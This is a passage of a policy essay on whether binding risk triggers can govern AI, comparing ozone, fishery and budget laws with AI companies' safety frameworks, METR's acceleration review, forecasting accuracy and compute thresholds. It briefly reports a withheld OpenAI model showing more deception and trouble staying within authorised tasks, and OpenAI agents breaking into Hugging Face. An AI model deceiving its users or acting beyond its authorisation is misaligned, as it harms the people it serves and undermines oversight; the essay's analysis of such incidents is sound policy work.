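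The countries have used the fast procedure many times, as UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* records. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-damaging chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Some changes were much smaller. In 1995 they cited the panels' assessments and cut one figure in the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of temporary substitutes, from 3.1 to 2.8 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). By 2018 the ozone layer was healing, and the United Nations (2018) expected it to recover around the middle of the century.

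The division of work helped in several ways. The panels didn't have to say whether the damage had crossed a legal line, so a government that disliked a control had less to gain from disputing an estimate. Governments had accepted the list of chemicals when they joined, and the votes changed only amounts and dates. Since the changes bound everyone, no country had to fear that a rival would delay ratification and keep selling cheap CFCs. An amendment agreed in 1990 also protected developing countries by requiring a two-thirds vote to include a majority of them and a majority of the other members (text in UNEP).

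The experts could also tell governments what was practical. Some members of the technology panel worked in industries that used the chemicals and knew which uses had good substitutes. Their industry ties created an obvious risk of capture, but their experience made a phase-out date harder to dismiss as naive. The countries still decided, so these ties mattered less than they would have if the panel's date had been binding.

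The treaty also had advantages that no procedure can create. A few companies made most CFCs, and several could profit from the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted controls but announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Richer countries paid for much of the change in poorer ones. Where substitutes were worse, the people bound by the rules resisted. American farmers who used the pesticide methyl bromide, for example, obtained exemptions for years after the phase-out date.

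Violations were also fairly easy to detect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Monitoring stations could detect the gas in the air without permission, whereas an outsider can't see what an AI company is testing on its own computers.

### Where the triggers gave way

The 1985 deficit law failed at every stage. Officials made the forecasts too optimistic, Congress raised the threshold for automatic cuts, and when the forecasts finally became realistic, Congress cancelled the cuts. Under the 2010 law, Congress mostly left the calculations alone and cancelled only the cuts. Opponents of the Medicare board acted before it had made a finding. Regulators interpreted the Delaney Clause's threshold loosely, and Congress blocked the ban the clause would have required on saccharin.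 The American catch limits and the ozone controls have largely held.

The difference depends partly on who was bound. Fishery councils and the FDA have to comply, dispute the evidence or ask Congress for help, while Congress can release itself. Procedural triggers therefore suit a legislature better. The mandates law, for example, is a nuisance to Congress, but not enough of one to be worth repealing.

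The effects of a binding rule also depend on how sharply the required action changes with the finding. If a scientific committee's estimate of a fish stock falls by 5%, the catch limit usually falls by a similar amount, and the fleet keeps working. But a finding under the Delaney Clause can remove a product entirely, however small the risk. An all-or-nothing rule gives a company close to the threshold a strong reason to dispute tiny differences in the measurements, and it gives officials who think the penalty absurd a reason to help the company.

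Regular correction also made the fishing rule more robust. Fish counts can be badly wrong, but new surveys and catch records eventually reveal the error, and regulators use them to set the next limit. Good data on the actual deficit were available, but the deficit law didn't use them, so overly optimistic forecasts carried no penalty. An estimated 15% chance that an AI model will help novices build a biological weapon is harder to correct than a fish count or a deficit forecast, because the estimate may still have been right even if nothing happens within the year.

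Four of these five laws are American, and a country with stricter party discipline or a stronger constitutional court might follow such laws more consistently. Still, the trigger in the earlier example, which halts releases once an estimate passes 10%, would depend on a forecast, like the deficit law, and impose an abrupt penalty, like the Delaney Clause. If a rule instead required more outside testing as the estimate rose, companies would gain less from arguing the estimate down from 11% to 9%.

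## Have AI companies kept to the triggers they set themselves?

AI companies have mostly done what their safety frameworks required at the time, but they have rewritten the frameworks, sometimes shortly before a requirement would have become burdensome. In November 2026 Anthropic announced it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Nine months earlier it had dropped its unconditional promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back that autumn, but neither decision seems to have followed automatically from a published threshold.

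### How a safety framework works

A company's safety framework ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities, and the company also chooses the tests for those capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, the company promises filters (classifiers) that block dangerous exchanges, rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model.

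Under a safety framework, the AI company that sells the product also sets the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and checks its own safeguards. American fishing law divides such work among scientists, councils and Congress.

Self-set triggers can still work. Anthropic says its policy sped up the development of the stricter safeguards it applied to Claude Opus 4, as AINews reports. But in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in those safeguards' classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but part of the protection was missing for those months even though the company had acted on its trigger.

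### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI that automates research. If AI systems did most of the work of improving AI, other dangers could arrive before anyone had prepared. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

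Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. The company compares the current pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Extra staff and chips don't count as automation. The trend must also seem likely to lead to faster progress still.

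Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI, so somebody has to estimate it. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so it also applies if the company only forecasts the doubling. That allows an earlier warning but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

### What METR found

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's progress from the inside between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but did not try those models themselves.

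Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. As with the Red Book's formulas for cancer in rats, the choice of method can determine whether a result crosses a threshold.

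METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but Anthropic's staff could not agree on a share. In informal polls, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR gave these polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run, and many quick experiments produce nothing useful.

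Readers can't check much of this. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

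Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to guard against. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which ones served which purpose.

### Was the August risk report too reassuring?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report's numbers that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

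METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) records that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading her colleagues' later assessment, thought Anthropic had now crossed it.

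Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible, but it left out the doubt. This is a subtler problem than falsifying results, because describing 1.97 as less than two is accurate but also implies that nothing needs to happen yet. An outside reviewer with access to the private version could point out the omission, although METR published its review almost three months after the report.

METR had found more basic faults in the February report, which relied partly on a staff survey. In a review that May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and criticised the survey's sample size and wording. Anthropic still gave METR far more access in the autumn.

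### What followed when Anthropic met the threshold

Anthropic disclosed the change in documents for investors before it sold shares to the public. On 2 November it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it wrote that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how quickly it was advancing overall, not on anything its existing models had shown.

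The new determination came five days after METR published its assessment. Outside scrutiny may have hastened it, but Anthropic had warned investors before then. The company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. US law makes companies liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than the safety framework to make Anthropic disclose this finding.

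The policy then called for several things:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats from staff or from other AI systems;
- systematic tests of whether Claude has dangerous tendencies;
- internal testers who find more ways around the safeguards than the outsiders in its reward programme;
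- public risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outsider.

None of these measures requires Anthropic to pause training or withhold a model. The company had also launched the security projects by April, seven months before it met the threshold. Its policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. For example, it says developers should show that even a malicious chief executive could not get much help from their models in causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it promises to stay in line with these recommendations only where it can be confident that its relevant competitors are doing so too.

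### Looser promises and more disclosure

Anthropic's earlier policy was much firmer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic (2026) publishes a log of its revisions, and the table lists the main ones.

| Version | Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
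| 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Looser |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two separate levels for automated AI research | Tighter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | The stricter security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unconditional promise to stop, but regular risk reports and published safety goals | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
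| 3.1 | April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | A clarification, according to Anthropic |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | A company trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |

Some of these changes were sensible, routine adjustments. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and argued that rushing tests made them worse.

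The timing of other changes looks more suspicious. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 and had to meet that standard. On 10 February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the older threshold for automated research. It replaced the policy two weeks later. The April clarification also mattered, because employees who feel twelve times faster would easily have passed a test of doubled productivity if their own estimates had been accepted.

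Anthropic attributes the February rewrite to competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023 and made its promise conditional on what rivals did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report.

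The trust that approves Anthropic's outside reviewers is a limited check. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### The models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports". These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

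This is better evidence of restraint than a new filter would be, because OpenAI gave up a planned product. But the loss was fairly brief, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI might also have withheld the model without any framework, because businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or does things they haven't authorised. A model that served customers perfectly but also helped a few of them build weapons would be a harder test of OpenAI's restraint.

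On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

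The delay was surprising given the October filing, from which Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But it may have very little effect. In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues, so delaying one large training run by six weeks sets progress back by far less than six weeks. The time could still be valuable if Anthropic uses it to fix a security weakness that it would otherwise have carried into the next model.

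### How far the law stands behind the frameworks

A law can require a company to publish a framework, to follow it, or to include particular thresholds and safeguards in it. The American state laws require the first two and leave most of the content to the company, while European rules go further.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company publish its framework? | Must it follow it? | Who sets the thresholds? |
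|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Yes | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Yes | Yes | The company |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but the AI Act's duties behind it are binding | It must give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary if needed | Yes, if it has signed | The company, for risks that the code lists |

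California's SB 53 covers the largest developers, as defined by computing power and revenue. They must explain how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and choose safeguards, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework. But it doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before the company must act, or what the company must then do. The company decides both, and it can change its threshold if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law is in effect a comply-or-explain rule based on the company's own standards.

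Even that rule may not cover the threshold Anthropic met in November. The company calls its scaling policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy would not necessarily break California law.

New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have enforced that ban regardless of what a company had written in its framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended act allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

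Signatories to the EU's code of practice must assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also define levels of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. The AI Office can dispute that judgement and use its powers under the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still requires it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

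### Did the triggers change what companies did?

The main evidence that AI companies have kept to their triggers is the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, METR's access to Anthropic, and Anthropic's willingness to declare a threshold met before it had firm proof. OpenAI's shelved model and Anthropic's training delay show that leading companies will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they are weaker evidence that companies keep to their triggers. Without its framework, Anthropic would have had no threshold to report on and METR would have had no public claim to correct.

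The opposing case is based on the revisions. Anthropic kept the threshold for automated research but removed the promise that would have made crossing it burdensome. It also described an estimate of almost two as less than two when the threshold was two.

The revisions are the stronger evidence of what a trigger can do by itself. Companies have adopted safeguards, such as filters, that let them keep selling a model, and they have published much that embarrassed them. They have been much less willing to stop because a rule written years earlier required it. When they held something back in 2026, their executives chose when to do so and for how long.

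Anthropic recommends in its own policy that third parties, rather than companies, decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is good enough. As a more immediate step, Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the unredacted version of METR's report.

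## How accurate must an AI risk forecast be before action depends on it?

A forecast that is usually wrong can still justify action if the burden of acting is small compared with the harm it prevents. A forecast that triggers action automatically must be more accurate, because a small error near the threshold changes what companies must do. Forecasters haven't shown that they can be this accurate about AI. In the best-documented tournament, they badly underestimated AI progress, and most forecasts of catastrophe can't be scored. Tests of what a model can do today are a more reliable basis for a trigger, but they can go out of date within months.

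### When is a warning worth acting on?

Suppose a government must decide whether to hold back a new model until its safeguards improve. Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm, L the size of the loss, r the share of that loss that holding the model back would prevent, and C the cost of holding it back. On average, acting prevents a loss of p × r × L, so it is worth the cost when

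p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the action threshold, the probability above which the government should act:

p* = C / (r × L)

If the delay costs $2 billion and would prevent half of a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%.

The closer a forecast is to this threshold, the more accurate it must be. In the earlier example, two teams put the danger from biological weapons at 5% and 25%. Both figures are above the 4% threshold, so the government should act whichever team is right. But if the delay cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20%, and the government would need to know which team to believe.

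The threshold also depends on the measure. If rival companies already sell similar models, holding back one of them might prevent only a tenth of the loss, which would also raise the threshold to 20%. An outside test of the safeguards might cost $0.2 billion and prevent a quarter of the loss. The test would be worth doing at any probability above 0.8%, so a government could require it for every new model without waiting for a warning.

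The formula is least helpful for the worst dangers. If the possible loss were $10 trillion, the threshold for the $2 billion delay would fall to 0.04%, and no forecaster has shown that they can tell a 0.04% chance of an AI disaster from a 0.01% chance. Anyone could also justify almost any restriction by naming a large enough loss. Setting a legal threshold of 10% means judging that acting costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which depends on values as well as evidence.

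### Why most alarms would be false

When dangerous models are rare, even a good test produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and assessors raise an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. The table shows the expected results for a thousand models.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
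| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real. That is still well above the 4% threshold, so the government should act on every alarm. The delays would cost $228 billion and prevent losses of $800 billion. Without the tests, the government would know only that 2% of models are dangerous, which is below the threshold, so it would let all of them through. Acting on every alarm would be worthwhile even if the assessors raised false alarms for up to 39% of safe models.

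The public would probably see it differently. If the assessors tested ten models a year, they would raise about one false alarm a year and a real one every six years. There is a 47% chance that the first five alarms would all be false. Each alarm would delay a product that people wanted, and many of the delayed models would later turn out to be harmless. The assessors might get little credit for a real alarm, because the public wouldn't see the harm it prevented.

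An advisory body can survive a run of false alarms more easily than an automatic trigger can, because ministers can review each warning and decline to act when acting would be too expensive. An automatic trigger imposes the full cost of every false alarm, and the companies that pay it will ask the legislature to change the law. For example, Congress suspended the saccharin ban within a year of the FDA's announcement. A legislature could easily repeal an AI trigger before the trigger had detected a dangerous model, even if it was working as its designers expected.

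If the government acted only when two independent tests both raised an alarm, it would delay about 23 models in a thousand, instead of 114 with one test, and 57% of the alarms would be real. The net benefit would rise slightly, from $572 billion to $595 billion, before counting the cost of the extra tests. But requiring both tests to agree would miss about seven of the twenty dangerous models, while one test would miss four. The tests' errors would also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange when both teams rely on the same company's data.

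### How well have forecasters predicted AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions now have known answers. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results.

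| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such surprise would prove little, but all four happened. The same improvement in language models produced them all, so they are not really four separate failures. Still, an assessment body that had relied on these forecasters would have expected dangerous capabilities too late. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon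 dioxide from the air than they did.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal but still didn't beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

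This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose assessors by their scores. A common measure of accuracy is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the thousand-model example, someone who always says that a model is safe has an error of 0.020. Someone who uses the test results, and puts the risk at 14% after an alarm and 0.5% otherwise, has an error of 0.018. The scores are nearly the same, although only the second forecaster gives warnings, which could prevent $800 billion in losses.

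The institute now runs a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same kinds of people repeatedly over three years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November 2026. Panelists can revise their views in later rounds. In the eighth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they returned to a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

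Even a careful survey can produce a number that doesn't mean what readers think. LEAP asked its panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after readers objected. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate might still answer 20%, expecting a fifth of the panel to disagree. The institute only had to correct its report, but if a law had required companies to stop releasing models once the figure reached 20%, they might already have stopped.

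### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about AI capabilities because those forecasts usually have a date and a clear result, but they mostly can't do this with forecasts of catastrophe. If someone gives a 5% chance of an AI disaster by 2100 and it doesn't happen, the forecast may have been right, too high or too low.

The ninth round of LEAP, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. It also asked about smaller harms from AI, financial losses from cybercrime, and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. Researchers can check answers to the second group of questions within a few years, so those answers are a better test of whether assessors understand how AI causes harm.

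The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, however, it found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-range accuracy and how high they rated the long-term risks. With only 38 questions, the study could have missed a weak correlation, and more results are due in 2030. Until then, a government can't settle a dispute between optimists and pessimists by checking whose forecasts have been more accurate.

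### Why a successful warning can't be checked

Predictions about people can change what people do. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing the economy. A traffic app makes its own report wrong when it reports that a road is empty and drivers fill it. Other predictions make themselves come true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently. A warning about AI is meant to prevent the harm it predicts. If companies respond and nothing bad happens, nobody can tell whether they prevented a disaster or reacted to a false alarm.

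In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true after people react to it, as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. A law that requires action once the forecast reaches a threshold breaks this condition. Suppose the risk is 15% if nobody acts and 7.5% if companies stop releasing models, and the law makes them stop when the forecast reaches 10%. No published forecast would then be correct, because a figure of 10% or more would make the companies stop, lowering the risk to 7.5%, and any lower figure would let them continue, leaving the risk at 15%.

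A gradual rule would avoid this. Suppose the danger starts at 15% and safeguards become stricter as the estimate rises, so that each percentage point in the estimate cuts the danger by half a point. If the assessors announced 10%, the danger would fall by five points to 10%, matching their estimate. But a law should depend on the danger if nobody acts, so assessors would still do better to publish two estimates, one for action and one for inaction, although only the estimate for the course actually taken could be tested.

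Even estimates that match events can be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, and gives examples in which such predictions explain none of the differences between cases.

Suppose regulators tightened the safeguards on each model until every model had a 2% chance of causing harm. An assessor who said 2% every time would be right on average, but would not help regulators decide which models needed the safeguards.

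Rewarding assessors for accuracy could make matters worse, because a false report can score better than an honest one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a forecaster can predict well either by learning what will happen or by steering events towards what is easy to predict. Suppose the true danger is 8%, just below the 10% trigger. If an assessor reports 8%, her expected squared error is 0.074. If she reports 10%, companies have to stop, the danger halves to 4%, and her expected squared error falls to 0.042.

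A regulator could in principle test the accuracy of warnings by ignoring some at random and seeing what happened, much as medical trials give some patients a placebo, but no government would release a model it believed dangerous to find out whether its advisers were right. The American deficit forecasts were also biased, but the error could be seen by comparing them with the actual deficit.

### How quickly does a measured threshold go stale?

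A law could require action when AI reaches a set test score, rather than relying on a forecast, but AI can go from failing a test to mastering it within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched a reasoning test in March 2026, it reported in "ARC-AGI-3" that people could solve every environment in it, while leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". A legal threshold of 50% that seemed remote in March would have been passed by November.

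The 100% score came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. The choice of setup would therefore have determined whether a law with a 90% threshold applied, so legislators would have to specify how to run the test as well as the score.

Several laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. Computing power is convenient because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. A developer that has trained one model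 above the threshold still has duties under SB 53, but the duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover its smaller models.

Better training methods are much of the reason a fixed compute threshold becomes less reliable over time. "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model.

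Lowering the threshold has a downside. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he said the cutoff could burden smaller developers and help richer laboratories, and that it was about a hundred times below the level of leading models. His worry about small companies is reasonable, but Kaplan's disclosure four days later suggests that the cutoff is much closer to many leading models than he said.

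The disclosure also matters for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing centres. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one participant worried that unmonitored centres might soon be powerful enough to train dangerous models. Another replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities need, and guessed that the strongest models still use more than 10^26 operations. Neither had Anthropic's figures for individual models, so the question remains open.

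### Can present measurements replace forecasts?

Supporters of binding rules can reply that a law can require action without relying on a forecast. It could apply when a model fails a safeguard test, or when a company can no longer monitor its own AI agents. Another team can repeat such a test, and a court can examine how the assessors ran it. If the result is wrong, the next test may reveal the error.

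Companies have begun to propose measurements of this kind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss takes no account of the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ considerably in what they can do.

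Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers three other quantities: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and check the figures. These measurements would be useful for a trigger, but METR has had difficulty with the first, which shows that present quantities can also be hard to measure.

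A trigger based on events can also miss the danger, even when its condition is clear and measurable. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. In the first prominent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and California said the breach did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

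California may now go further than its existing law. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order a shutdown in an emergency. An official could use that power after an incident that no one had listed in advance, but would have to decide under pressure whether it was an emergency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the existing law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The problem of false alarms supports this approach, because better tests would reduce the number of false alarms from any later trigger.

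Policymakers still need some forecasting alongside measurements, because safeguards take time to build. If a new safeguard takes a year to develop, the complexity of the tasks AI can handle will grow three- to eightfold in that time, at the rate the UN panel found. If a law required work to start only when a model reached the dangerous level, the safeguard would be a year late, so the threshold would have to be between an eighth and a third of that level. Legislators would have to use a forecast to choose the figure, but they could correct it each time assessors tested a new model.

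## Does binding force make an assessment body easier to capture?

Binding force gives companies more reason to influence an assessment body, because they gain far more from changing a finding that can stop a product than one that ministers may ignore. But advisory bodies aren't safe from capture either. The American AI institute can't bind anyone, yet since 2025 the government has narrowed its mandate, pushed out a director and stopped it from publishing its research. Binding force can also make capture easier to detect, since binding decisions usually come with written reasons and court review.

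### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that the state's "power to prohibit or compel" makes it a potential resource or threat to every industry (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). A licence requirement, for example, can keep new competitors out of a market. Stigler's central claim was that industries generally acquire their own regulation and benefit most from it. His article made the idea of "regulatory capture" famous, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it.

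Stigler told researchers to work out a law's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find, because almost every policy benefits somebody. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things:

- what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that critics could prove it wrong;
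- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss note that a letter scholars often cite as evidence of capture shows only what its writer expected of the regulator, and can't show what the regulator did. In the letter, written in 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because it would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things".

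In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Someone who follows Stigler might suspect that Anthropic wants a rule that smaller rivals can't afford. That suspicion is plausible, but to show capture, a critic would need an actual law that protected Anthropic at the public's expense and evidence that Anthropic had worked for that result.

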